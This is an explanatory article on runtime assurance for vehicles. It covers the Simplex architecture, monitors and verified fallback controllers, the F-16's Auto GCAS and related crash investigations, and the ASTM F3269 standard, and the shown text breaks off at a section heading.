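# Runtime assurance: falling back to verified controllers when assumptions break

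## What runtime assurance is and what it guarantees

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a vehicle safe while software that nobody has fully verified is driving it. A small, verified program checks the vehicle's state many times a second. If the vehicle nears a state it could not recover from, the program switches control from the unverified software to a simpler, verified controller. The idea dates from the 1990s, when the unverified software was typically a new version of an industrial control program. Today the unverified software is often a neural network. Engineers have applied runtime assurance to laboratory pendulums, drones, spacecraft and fighter aircraft, where the best-known example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS).

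The main attraction of runtime assurance is its mathematical guarantee. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the vehicle, its sensors, its surroundings and its computers, and an enemy who understands the system will try to make those assumptions false.

### Why not verify the controller itself?

Verifying a controller means showing, by proof or by testing thorough enough to replace proof, that it meets its requirements in every situation it may encounter. This is feasible for a small program but gets much harder as the program grows. Engineers rely on unverifiable components anyway, as the computer scientist Lui Sha points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. For example, a patient recovering from surgery may control a morphine pump by pressing a button for more. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the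 patient does. In one flight control system that Sha describes, a flight guidance system steers the autopilot. The autopilot meets Level A, the highest safety level in the aviation software standard DO-178B, but the guidance system is so complex that it reaches only Level C.

Learned controllers make the problem worse. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, scales badly to large neural networks and needs a precise statement of what to prove. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, observe that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, whereas a vision network works on pixels. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, add three practical problems. Networks give unreliable outputs on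 scenes unlike their training data. Small malicious changes to the input, including printed patches placed in the street, can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. The graphics processors that make networks fast on average also make the delay of any single computation hard to predict, which matters because a late command can destabilise a vehicle just as a wrong one can.

Such controllers may still work well most of the time. In their paper on *SOTER*, a programming framework for runtime assurance, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) had a drone fly repeatedly between four waypoints under a controller from PX4, an off-the-shelf autopilot. The controller favoured speed, and on some fast manoeuvres it overshot into obstacles. A second controller, trained from data to fly a figure of eight, mostly kept to the path but occasionally strayed dangerously far from it. Both were usable for most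 of the mission, so discarding them would waste good performance, but relying on them alone would eventually crash a drone.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a drone is flying down a street. Its sensors measure position and speed, and an estimator turns the readings into an estimate of the drone's state. The **advanced controller**, which is capable but unverified, uses that estimate to compute a command for the motors. The **fallback controller**, which is simpler and verified, computes its own command, perhaps to brake and hover. The **monitor** uses the state estimate to determine whether the advanced controller may keep control, and the **switch** passes exactly one of the two commands to the motors. The loop repeats with new sensor readings as the drone moves. Once the drone is well clear of danger, the monitor can return control to the advanced controller.

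Simplex papers often call the fallback the baseline or safety controller, while ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft, calls it the recovery function.

The monitor's decision depends on two sets of states. The **safe set** contains the states that the vehicle must never leave, such as those in which it has not hit anything. The smaller **recoverable set** contains the states from which the fallback can keep the vehicle inside the safe set for as long as required. A car heading for a wall two metres away at 100 kilometres an hour is still in the safe set because it has not crashed, but it is outside the recoverable set because the fallback can no longer prevent a crash. Designers therefore place a **trigger threshold** inside the recoverable set, with enough margin for the monitor to run and the fallback to take effect.

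Where the components run also matters. Nesti and colleagues put the sensing, monitor, fallback and link to the motors in one protected part of a chip, under an operating system with predictable timing, and the neural network in another part, under Linux. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath both operating systems, keeps the two parts separate. The verified components should then keep working if the network crashes, runs late or is taken over by an intruder.

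### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement comes from the Simplex architecture, which Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute because factories and armed forces were afraid to upgrade their control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant where researchers had found a better process, but the line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the code had stopped production.

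The usual protection against computer failure was to run copies of a program on several machines and take the majority output. Copies share every design error, so voting does not protect against bugs. It also creates what the report calls the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the machines, the old ones outvote them, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system. Simplex replaced identical copies with "analytic redundancy", in which two components may behave differently as long as both meet the same requirements. For example, an oxygen mask is analytically redundant to a pressurised cabin. A new controller therefore had to keep the plant within its limits but did not have to match the old controller's output.

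Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software as it ran and insert any bugs they liked, and reported that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. They also claimed that a version with three computers could withstand a saboteur with full administrator rights, provided the sabotage stayed within one computer, though an attacker might sabotage more than one.

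*Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented the method to control engineers, again as a way to change software safely while a system runs. The same four researchers applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998).

The more general argument came in Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), which questioned the belief that diverse software is robust software. The belief lay behind N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. Sha's objection was partly about money. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on his own, puts the chance that a program runs for a time *t*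 without failing at

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Take a program that would fail once in ten years on average if it received the whole budget. Its chance of getting through one year is 90.5%. Now divide the budget among three versions and let them vote. Each version fails three times as often, and the chance that at least two survive the year falls to 83.3%. Alternatively, spend half the budget on the complex program and half on a backup one-tenth as complex. The chance that at least one of them survives is 99.6%.

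These figures are calculated from a formula that was chosen for convenience and is not a measured law, though it fits the observations that complexity causes bugs and that the last few bugs are the hardest to remove. The calculations also assume a perfect switch and independent failures. For N-version programming, there is good evidence that failures are not independent. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes how students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, which the researchers then ran on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, and voting in groups of three reduced this to 0.004%. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about 0.00015%, a rate more than twenty times lower. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate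 of N-version programming, blamed a casual programming process. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA group had since reached the same conclusion with programs written much as Avizienis recommended.

Diversity still has serious defenders. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, describes it as the nuclear industry's established defence against software faults that identical copies share. Simplex is also a form of diversity, with two quite different controllers, but it differs in that one of them is simple enough to verify.

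Sha's favourite illustration is sorting a list with two programs, a slow one that engineers can verify and a fast one that they can't. They let the fast program rearrange the items, check that the result is in order, and run the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. The answer is always right, whatever is wrong with the fast program. Vehicles are harder because often no check can establish that a steering command is correct. But even a poor command is safe to execute if the vehicle would remain recoverable afterwards.

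Sha found the same principle in the Boeing 777. The aircraft has a sophisticated normal controller that optimises flight over a wide range of conditions, and a secondary controller based on Boeing 747 control laws that had by then been in service for more than 25 years. Sha writes that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope, so that there is always a dependable fallback.

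### The guarantee

The guarantee of runtime assurance is a conditional statement:

*If the vehicle starts in the recoverable set, and the five assumptions below hold, then it stays in the safe set, whatever the advanced controller does.*

The proof by Desai and colleagues shows why the guarantee holds whatever the advanced controller does. At fixed intervals, their monitor computes whether any commands could take the vehicle out of the safe set within the next two intervals. If so, the fallback takes over and acts before the vehicle can leave the set. If not, the advanced controller can safely continue until the next check. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so it could be a neural network, a buggy prototype or a program under an attacker's control. The designers need to know only the range of commands it can issue.

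Runtime assurance makes a system more cautious, because the advanced controller may go only where the fallback could rescue the vehicle. A conservative fallback, or a loose estimate of what it can do, shrinks the space in which the advanced controller can act. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to enlarge that space on a mobile robot by switching among several fallbacks to suit the situation. Their decision step took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, so the method need not require much computation.

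### The five assumptions

**Runtime assurance assumes that the vehicle model is right.** Engineers calculate the recoverable set from equations that describe how the vehicle responds to commands. Ice on a wing or an attacker's gunfire can change that response. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge that the original Simplex design may no longer work after a physical failure, and they propose a version meant to cope with such failures.

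**Runtime assurance assumes that measurements are true within a stated error.** MIT Sloan Management Review's *Understanding and Managing Complexity Risk* describes how defective software on a Malaysia Airlines 777 gave the flight computers false speed and acceleration data, which sent the aircraft on a 3,000-foot roller-coaster ride. Switching to a simpler controller doesn't help if it reads the same false data. An enemy can also feed a system false data by broadcasting counterfeit satellite navigation signals.

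The guarantee assumes that disturbances stay within a bound. Wind is the standard example, and a gust stronger than the designers allowed for breaks the assumption. In their drone study, Desai and colleagues assumed that there was no wind and that all obstacles were stationary, with positions known beforehand. An opponent can also break the assumption deliberately, for example by flying a second drone into the first one's escape route, and will choose the moment when this does the most damage.

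The guarantee assumes that the verified parts run correctly and on time. A faulty program can use so much processor time that the monitor fails to run on time. The design in the 1995 Simplex report guards against this by giving the safety software higher priority. An intruder can also alter the monitor itself. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) developed *S3A*, a security-minded version of Simplex, in response to Stuxnet, a computer worm that ended the common belief that industrial control systems were immune to such attacks.

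**Runtime assurance assumes that the fallback is available and leads somewhere safe.** A drone with a nearly empty battery may have to land at once, possibly on a motorway. If the fallback is to fly home by a fixed route, an enemy can trigger it and wait along the route.

Sha says engineers must verify that the simple component is protected from the complex software's faults, runs on time and functions correctly. These requirements all fall under the assumption about the verified parts. The other assumptions concern the physical world, where engineers can gather evidence but cannot prove that future conditions will match the model.

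### What the proof leaves open

Before the vehicle moves, engineers can use mathematics and testing to determine whether the fallback is safe while the assumptions hold. Much of the literature deals with this question.

Runtime assurance does not guarantee that the system will detect a failed assumption. The monitor uses the same measurements as the rest of the system. If those measurements are false but look ordinary, it will calculate that the vehicle is comfortably inside the recoverable set right up to the crash. Accidental faults often leave a trace, such as a sensor that disagrees with its neighbours, but an attacker has every reason to remove it.

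Even a prompt and correct alarm helps only if the system can still do something safe. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) worked with a laboratory fleet of small cars that kept colliding and whose estimated positions could be wrong. She rebuilt the vision system along Simplex lines so that it reported its confidence in each location, and cars whose location was uncertain stopped. In trials the system reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time. Those cars could always stop, but an aeroplane in flight cannot. If its position and altitude data are both false, its crew or software may detect that something is wrong and still have no manoeuvre that anyone has shown to be safe.

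## Choosing a hazard a fallback can handle: automatic ground collision avoidance

An aeroplane cannot stop and wait for help, but one about to hit the ground can usually escape by levelling its wings and pulling up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this when the pilot does not. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it over nearly three decades, and the U.S. Air Force has used it on F-16 fighters since 2014. It has a good record in service, in large part because its developers chose a hazard that a simple manoeuvre can usually avoid.

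Pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground, which investigators call controlled flight into terrain. This can happen when a pilot blacks out in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up in cloud, or concentrates on a target and does not notice the ground approaching. Mayer's *Symposium presents case study in saving lives*, written some years before Auto GCAS entered service, reported that 87 F-16s and 69 lives had been lost this way since 1979. The manufacturer's web page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* both attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The laboratory also attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to them, while the company gives 26% of "aircraft losses", which may cover more than the F-16.

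Earlier systems only warned the pilot. According to Fighter Sweep, a website about military flying, the F-16's old warning usually came late or when the aircraft was already very low, and it also produced false alarms. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, point out that even a perfect warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, and a conscious one may misread it or fly the escape maneuver badly. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, had already concluded that reducing accident rates much further would require a system that takes control.

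### How Auto GCAS works

In runtime assurance terms, the pilot is the advanced controller and, like the patient with the morphine pump, cannot be verified. The fallback controller is an automatic routine that flies one manoeuvre. The monitor is a program that continually checks whether that manoeuvre would still clear the ground.

The monitor needs the aircraft's position, speed and orientation. On the F-16, these come from a unit that combines GPS with inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's movement using onboard sensors. The monitor looks up the position in a digital terrain database, a stored map of ground heights, and examines the ground around the aircraft and along its projected path. It also uses a model of the aircraft's performance to predict the path of a recovery.

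A simplified calculation shows what this prediction involves. Suppose that the wings are already level, the speed *v* stays constant, and the aircraft pulls *n* g, meaning that its wings produce lift equal to *n* times its weight. The height it loses while levelling out from a dive at angle γ is

h = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. At 550 knots in a 45-degree dive, a 5-g pull-up takes about 1,900 feet. The aircraft is also losing about 650 feet of height every second before the pull-up begins. If it needs one second to roll its wings level, that second adds a third to the height required. A late decision is therefore expensive, and so is a poor estimate of how quickly the aircraft rolls.

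The pilot keeps control until any more delay would leave the predicted recovery too little clearance above the ground, and then the flight control computer takes over. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash in South Korea in May 2023 describes the manoeuvre as an abrupt roll to wings level followed by a pull of about 5 g. The pilot can choose the minimum clearance before the flight. Two chevrons on the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot, move toward each other as the recovery approaches, so an alert pilot can anticipate it. Once the danger has passed, the system returns control to the pilot.

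The neural network in the Simplex systems described earlier cannot overrule the monitor, but an F-16 pilot can override Auto GCAS or turn it off. The guarantee therefore holds only if the pilot leaves the system on and does not override it. An unconscious pilot will not override it, but a disoriented pilot might, because a dive can feel like level flight.

### Do no harm, do not impede, avoid collision

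The designers followed three rules, which Lyons and colleagues give in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft.
2. Do not impede: the system must not interfere with the mission.
3. Avoid collision: the system must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

The system's purpose comes last because an F-16 is rarely in danger of hitting the ground, so a system that can take the controls has far more opportunities to cause an accident than to prevent one. An unexpected 5-g pull-up beneath another aircraft in a formation could kill both crews. Interference matters because pilots can switch off a system that annoys them. The engineers used flight tests to find how late a recovery had to start to avoid being a nuisance to pilots.

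This order has two drawbacks. A recovery that starts at the last moment leaves little room for errors in the map, the position or the performance model. Putting "do no harm" first is also a reason to make the system stand down when its data look doubtful, even though the aircraft may need it at that moment.

Lyons and colleagues say that Auto GCAS was designed to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents. This figure is a target based on past accidents, not a success rate measured in service. Flight tests provide direct evidence that the manoeuvre works. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Safety First* reports that the test team at Edwards Air Force Base in California completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. The last flight crossed Death Valley and the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. But deliberate dives by test pilots cannot reproduce every fault that can occur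 on an ordinary flight, and the accident reports below include one such fault.

### Saves in service

Lockheed Martin has published the head-up display video from one of the saves. A student training with the Arizona Air National Guard's 152nd Fighter Squadron blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the F-16 dived towards the ground. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and started to pull up. The student then regained consciousness and helped complete the recovery by pulling harder.

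Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes what appears to be the same incident, and the pilot's visit less than four months later to the squadron that had tested the system. According to Air Force Reserve Command, they met in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a pilot from the test squadron who died in a ground collision in 2001 with a photographer, Judson Brohmer. The squadron's commander said that Auto GCAS could have saved both men, but their jet did not have it.

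Published totals of aircraft and pilots saved differ, probably because they date from different times:

| Source | Aircraft | Pilots | Date of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory, article on the congressional report | 10 | 11 | Between July 2020, the date of the latest save it mentions, and summer 2022, when it expects further tests |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, summary of the system | 11 | 12 | Undated; presumably later than the total of 10 |
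| Lockheed Martin | 12 | 13 | Undated; presumably the latest |

The middle row comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which counts from September 2014. Lockheed Martin's page describes the system's introduction on another fighter in June 2019 as a future event, yet its total is higher than the laboratory's, which dates from July 2020 or later. The company must have updated the number without rewriting the text around it. Every row has one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the F-16s was a two-seater.

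Each save is strong evidence that Auto GCAS can rescue a pilot who would otherwise have died. To calculate a success rate, we would also need to know how often aircraft with the system still hit the ground. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says that Auto GCAS has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the Block 40 and 50 versions of the F-16. His employer helped develop the system, but a dozen saves make his confidence understandable.

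Lockheed Martin says Auto GCAS operates on more than 600 Block 40 and 50 F-16s, and planned to add it to the older Block 30 aircraft in 2020. Flight tests on the newer F-35 fighter finished in 2018, and the Air Force introduced the system on that aircraft in 2019. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* describes a version that prompts the pilot to act and takes over if there is no response. The F-35 programme office expects Auto GCAS to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet.

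The ground is the same hazard for the F-35 as for the F-16, but the model of how the aircraft manoeuvres had to change. Lyons and colleagues found that pilots' sense of when a recovery should begin carries over from one aircraft to another once the calculation includes each aircraft's aerodynamics. Work on the F-16 also continues. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the Air Force as still expanding and upgrading the system.

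### What happens when navigation data fail

Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a map, so it might fail when the aircraft loses its position. Several F-16s have crashed after navigation faults, but only some of these accidents are relevant to Auto GCAS.

On the night of 8 December 2020, an F-16 pilot took off from Truax Field in Wisconsin and found that his GPS receiver was tracking no satellites. He tried to realign the inertial navigation system in flight, a procedure that removes some information from the pilot's displays. He was wearing night vision goggles, which narrow the field of view, and he lost sight of the other aircraft in his formation as it entered cloud. He then became disoriented and dived into a forest in Michigan at more than 600 knots. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash names his failure to recover from disorientation as the cause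 and the degraded GPS as a contributing factor.

The investigators reconstructed the dive from radar data. At one point the aircraft was 7,500 feet above sea level, in a 45-degree dive at 550 knots. They calculated that an immediate 7-g pull-up, with the engine at idle and the speedbrakes out, would have levelled it in about 2,000 feet, so it was still recoverable. The dive then steepened to about 90 degrees. The pilot reached an estimated maximum of 4 g, which would have required 3,500 to 4,000 feet even from the earlier, shallower dive. (The simplified formula above gives 1,300 feet at 7 g and 2,500 feet at 4 g, partly because it assumes that the full pull begins instantly.)

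The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, so the crash provides no evidence about how the system performs without GPS, although it looks like the kind of accident the system is meant to prevent.

The aircraft did have a simpler ground advisory, which warns the pilot when the height above the ground falls to what a 4-g pull-up would need, plus a buffer. The advisory gets its height from a radar altimeter on the aircraft's belly, which cannot measure the distance to the ground when the aircraft is in an extreme attitude. The investigators concluded that the F-16 was outside the altimeter's working range throughout its steep, banked dive until impact, and that the pilot would therefore have received no advisory. A terrain map gives the height of the ground whichever way the aircraft is pointing, but it gives the wrong height if the aircraft's estimated position is wrong.

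On 11 December 2023, an F-16 from Kunsan Air Base in South Korea was in thick cloud when its GPS-inertial unit failed, about a quarter of an hour after takeoff. The pilot turned to the standby attitude indicator, a backup instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level, climbing or banking, but it had already been giving faulty readings. The pilot descended in search of clear air, using altitude and speed information from another pilot, became disoriented and ejected. Seventh Air Force's official summary, *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*, gives the ejection altitude as 1,730 feet above sea level. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that investigators could not establish why the unit had failed, because the flight recorder was lost with the aircraft, but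 considered a loss of power most likely. Neither account mentions Auto GCAS, so neither establishes whether the aircraft had it or whether it was working.

Another F-16 based at Kunsan, which crashed on 6 May 2023, did have Auto GCAS. About 11 seconds after takeoff from Osan Air Base, as it was entering cloud, the aircraft lost part of its electrical power. This disrupted the GPS-inertial unit, and Auto GCAS failed. The pilot also lost a related system for starting an automatic recovery by hand. The U.S. Air Force investigators state that Auto GCAS did not return the aircraft to level flight because it had failed and the GPS-inertial unit was offline.

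Meanwhile the main attitude indicator still responded to the pilot's controls, but its readings were wrong, and nothing in the cockpit showed that it had failed. Just over a minute after the power loss, the displayed pitch jumped up 18.2 degrees in under a second while the pilot was pushing the nose down. He briefly saw the ground through a gap in the cloud and used it to level the aircraft, but back in the cloud he could not reconcile his main and standby instruments. He had practised with instruments that froze or failed outright, but never with one that kept working and gave false readings. He came out of the cloud too low to recover and ejected safely 710 feet above the ground.

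The pilot knew he was disoriented, and disorientation is one of the main reasons an F-16 pilot needs Auto GCAS. But the fault that disoriented him had also disabled Auto GCAS, because the system and his main instruments both relied on the GPS-inertial unit. Sha's calculation of the benefit of a simple backup assumed that the two controllers fail independently. Here the pilot and the automatic recovery routine, though very different, lost the information they needed within moments of each other. The investigators could not determine what caused the power loss, so it is hard to say whether a separate power supply or a second navigation unit would have helped.

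The aircraft's computers recorded that Auto GCAS had failed, and the system did not pull up in response to bad data, which is consistent with the rule to do no harm. The attitude indicator's failure was more dangerous because the indicator gave plausible false readings and no warning. An enemy who fakes navigation signals would try to cause this kind of failure.

### Why terrain suits a fallback

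Suppose that the recovery began now. Let x(t) be the aircraft's predicted position over the ground after *t* seconds, z(t) its predicted height above sea level and H(x) the height of the terrain at position x. The aircraft is recoverable if

z(t) − H(x(t)) ≥ c

at every moment until it is climbing safely away, where c is the required clearance. The monitor orders the switch just before this stops being true. Each part of the condition is unusually easy to deal with when the hazard is the ground.

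Surveyors have already measured H, so the monitor can look it up using the aircraft's position instead of having to detect a mountain in a camera image or on radar. The map can contain errors, and it will not show a mast put up last month, but engineers can check it before the flight.

H also does not depend on time. A mountain does not move during the recovery, so the monitor has to predict only the aircraft's movement. If the hazard were moving, the monitor would need H(x, t), and its error would grow the further ahead it looked. A mountain does not respond to the manoeuvre either. If the hazard were an opponent, H would depend on what the aircraft did, and the monitor would have to consider every possible response.

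The system also has only one recovery path to calculate. Pulling up takes an aircraft away from the ground almost anywhere, so the designers could choose one manoeuvre, verify it thoroughly and build the monitor around it. A slow aircraft in a steep valley may not have enough speed to climb over the ridge ahead, but such exceptions are rare enough for a single manoeuvre to provide most of the benefit.

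Predicting x(t) and z(t) requires an accurate model of the aircraft. The F-16 had been flying for about 35 years when Auto GCAS entered service, and the manufacturer knew how it rolls and pulls up. A small experimental drone carrying an unfamiliar load would be harder to predict, even over the same terrain.

Finally, people are unlikely to dispute whether a recovery succeeded, because the condition is only that the aircraft clears the ground by the required distance. Test pilots could therefore fly hundreds of recoveries and engineers could judge every one. To verify that a car obeys an instruction to "drive considerately", engineers would first have to agree on what counts as success.

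### A checklist for other hazards

We can ask whether any other hazard has these properties. The May 2023 crash adds the question of whether a fault could disable the fallback at the moment it creates the need for it. Collisions between friendly aircraft make a good test case because the Air Force Research Laboratory has also developed a system for them. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) combines ground collision avoidance with a last-moment manoeuvre to avoid other aircraft.

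| Question about the hazard | Answer for a collision between friendly aircraft |
|---|---|
| Can the monitor tell where the hazard is? | Only if the other aircraft transmits its position, or sensors on board can find it. |
| Will the hazard stay still while the fallback acts? | No. The monitor has to predict the paths of both aircraft. |
| Is the hazard indifferent to what the vehicle does? | No, but friendly pilots and computers can coordinate their escapes. |
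| Does one manoeuvre almost always work? | No. The best way to turn depends on where the other aircraft is going. |
| Do engineers know how the vehicle responds to commands? | Yes, and for friendly aircraft they can obtain models of both. |
| Can engineers define success as something they can measure? | Yes. The aircraft must stay a certain distance apart. |
| Will the fallback's data and power survive the faults that create the hazard? | Not necessarily. A radio failure could leave both aircraft without the other's position. |

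Designers can still address a hazard that gets a "no", but they must provide what is missing by other means, which can be difficult. The laboratory reports that Auto ICAS performed well in flight tests in 2017, so the method worked with moving aircraft, but the programme stalled because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link, an encrypted radio connection for quickly exchanging their positions, speeds and altitudes. The link used in the tests was unsuitable for operational service for technical and logistical reasons. The Air Force has lost an average of one F-16 a year to mid-air collisions, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense projects that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040 on the F-16 and F-35 alone.

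Encryption matters because the position reports replace the terrain map, and an enemy who could forge them could make an aircraft swerve to avoid another that isn't there. The method also depends on the other aircraft's cooperation, and a hostile pilot will not transmit a true position and may wait to exploit the automatic escape.

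## Setting the scope and requirements: ASTM F3269

Once engineers have chosen a hazard, they must decide which conditions the monitor and fallback have to work in, and write requirements that someone else can check. For aircraft, the main guide is F3269, a voluntary standard from ASTM International. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), contains 31 mandatory clauses, none of which mentions an enemy, and a rule for working out where a system gives protection.

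### Origins and editions

According to NASA, the standard grew out of its work on small drones, in which several monitors supervised one vehicle. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, became interested, and ASTM formed a working group to turn the idea into a standard. ASTM published the nine-page *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* in 2017.

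In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021) describe the thinking behind the 2021 edition of the standard. They come from the Technical University of Munich, the German Aerospace Center, the FAA, Boeing and the small company Nodein Autonomy. Boeing's George Wilber chaired the group that revised the standard.

The first edition covered drone flight. The second covers any "larger system" that contains an unverified component. This might be a whole aircraft or, as Nagarajan and colleagues suggest, only its propulsion system. A person can also serve as the unverified component, as the pilot does in Auto GCAS, or as the fallback.

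ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, shows that the definition of the unverified component also changed. In 2017 it meant software whose behaviour is hard to predict. It now means any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance practices, so even a reliable car part counts if it has not gone through them. The new edition is also meant to let companies upgrade the unverified component after certification with few changes to the approval, which was the original purpose of Simplex.

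ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active, and there appears to be no later revision.

### ASTM's vocabulary

Most of the standard's terms have a direct equivalent among those introduced earlier:

| Term in F3269 | Equivalent |
|---|---|
| Complex function | Advanced controller |
| Input manager | State estimator, with added checks on the data it supplies to the monitor and fallback |
| Safety monitor | Monitor |
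| RTA switch | Switch |
| Recovery function | Fallback controller |
| Predefined bounds | Edge of the safe set |
| Safety monitor trigger threshold | Trigger threshold |

The term "recovery region" is misleading because it refers to everything between the trigger threshold and the predefined bounds, which isn't the same as the recoverable set. If the designers put the threshold too close to the bounds, the vehicle can be in the recovery region when the fallback can no longer save it.

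### Working out the coverage

The coverage of a system is the range of conditions in which it has both a monitor and a fallback that engineers have assured. To assure a component, in ASTM's sense, is to gather enough evidence that it meets an acceptable level of rigour. The designer lists the conditions in which each fallback is known to keep the vehicle safe and combines the lists, then does the same for the conditions in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is the overlap:

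coverage = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Here F₁, F₂ and so on are the sets of conditions for the fallbacks, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those for the monitors. The symbol ∪ means "in at least one of these sets" and ∩ means "in both".

Suppose a company wants its advanced controller to fly an aeroplane at 40 to 300 knots. Its engineers have assured one fallback for 50 to 250 knots and one monitor for 80 to 300 knots.

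| Airspeed (knots) | Assured monitor? | Assured fallback? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 | No | No | No |
| 50–80 | No | Yes | No |
| 80–250 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 250–300 | Yes | No | No |

The coverage is 80 to 250 knots, so the company must restrict the advanced controller to those speeds. If the aeroplane lands at 70 knots, a pilot or a verified autopilot will have to land it. The company could instead add a second monitor that works at 40 to 100 knots. This would extend the coverage down to 50 knots, the lowest speed at which the fallback works.

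Coverage can also have gaps. If the engineers had assured the fallback only at 50 to 120 and 160 to 250 knots, the advanced controller could fly at 100 knots or at 200 but could not accelerate from one to the other. Real systems have many more dimensions than speed, and Nagarajan and colleagues mention control authority, field of view and sensor range. Designers also cannot treat each dimension separately, because a fallback may work at 250 knots only at high altitude.

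With several monitors and fallbacks, the formula can overstate the protection. For example, an aeroplane's only monitor might calculate the last moment for a pull-up, while its only fallback at low speed is a parachute. The formula counts low speed as covered because a monitor and a fallback both exist there, but the parachute may need more height than the pull-up, and the monitor would then release it too late. Nagarajan and colleagues' more careful condition is that at every operating point, some monitor must be able to detect the misbehaviour and trigger a *suitable* fallback. ASTM also requires the monitor to select a suitable fallback, but in a separate clause. A careful designer would match each monitor with the fallbacks it can trigger in time and find the overlap for each pair before combining the results.

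### Four scenarios

Suppose that a drone must stay below 400 feet and that its monitor triggers at 350. ASTM describes four scenarios, which for this drone would be:

- The drone stays below 350 feet and the advanced controller keeps control.
- The drone climbs past 350 feet and the fallback brings it down. The advanced controller resumes once its commands are acceptable again.
- The fallback holds the drone at 370 feet but cannot bring it lower, or the advanced controller keeps demanding a climb. The fallback remains in control.
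- The fallback cannot stop the climb and the drone passes 400 feet. The runtime assurance system has failed.

The third scenario counts as safe, and designers sometimes want it. The German Aerospace Center's cargo drone project, described by Nagarajan and colleagues, uses runtime assurance to enforce a geofence, a virtual boundary that keeps the aircraft away from populated areas. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, the fallback ends the flight without handing control back. But an attacker who can trigger this response can end the drone's mission without causing anything ASTM would call a failure.

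All four scenarios assume that the fallback takes over whenever the vehicle passes the threshold. If false satellite signals make the drone's height read 300 feet when it is really at 450, the monitor's readings match the first scenario. But the drone has left the safe set with the advanced controller still flying it, which none of the four scenarios covers.

### Mandatory clauses and recommendations

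ASTM standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The main requirements in F3269 concern the following matters.

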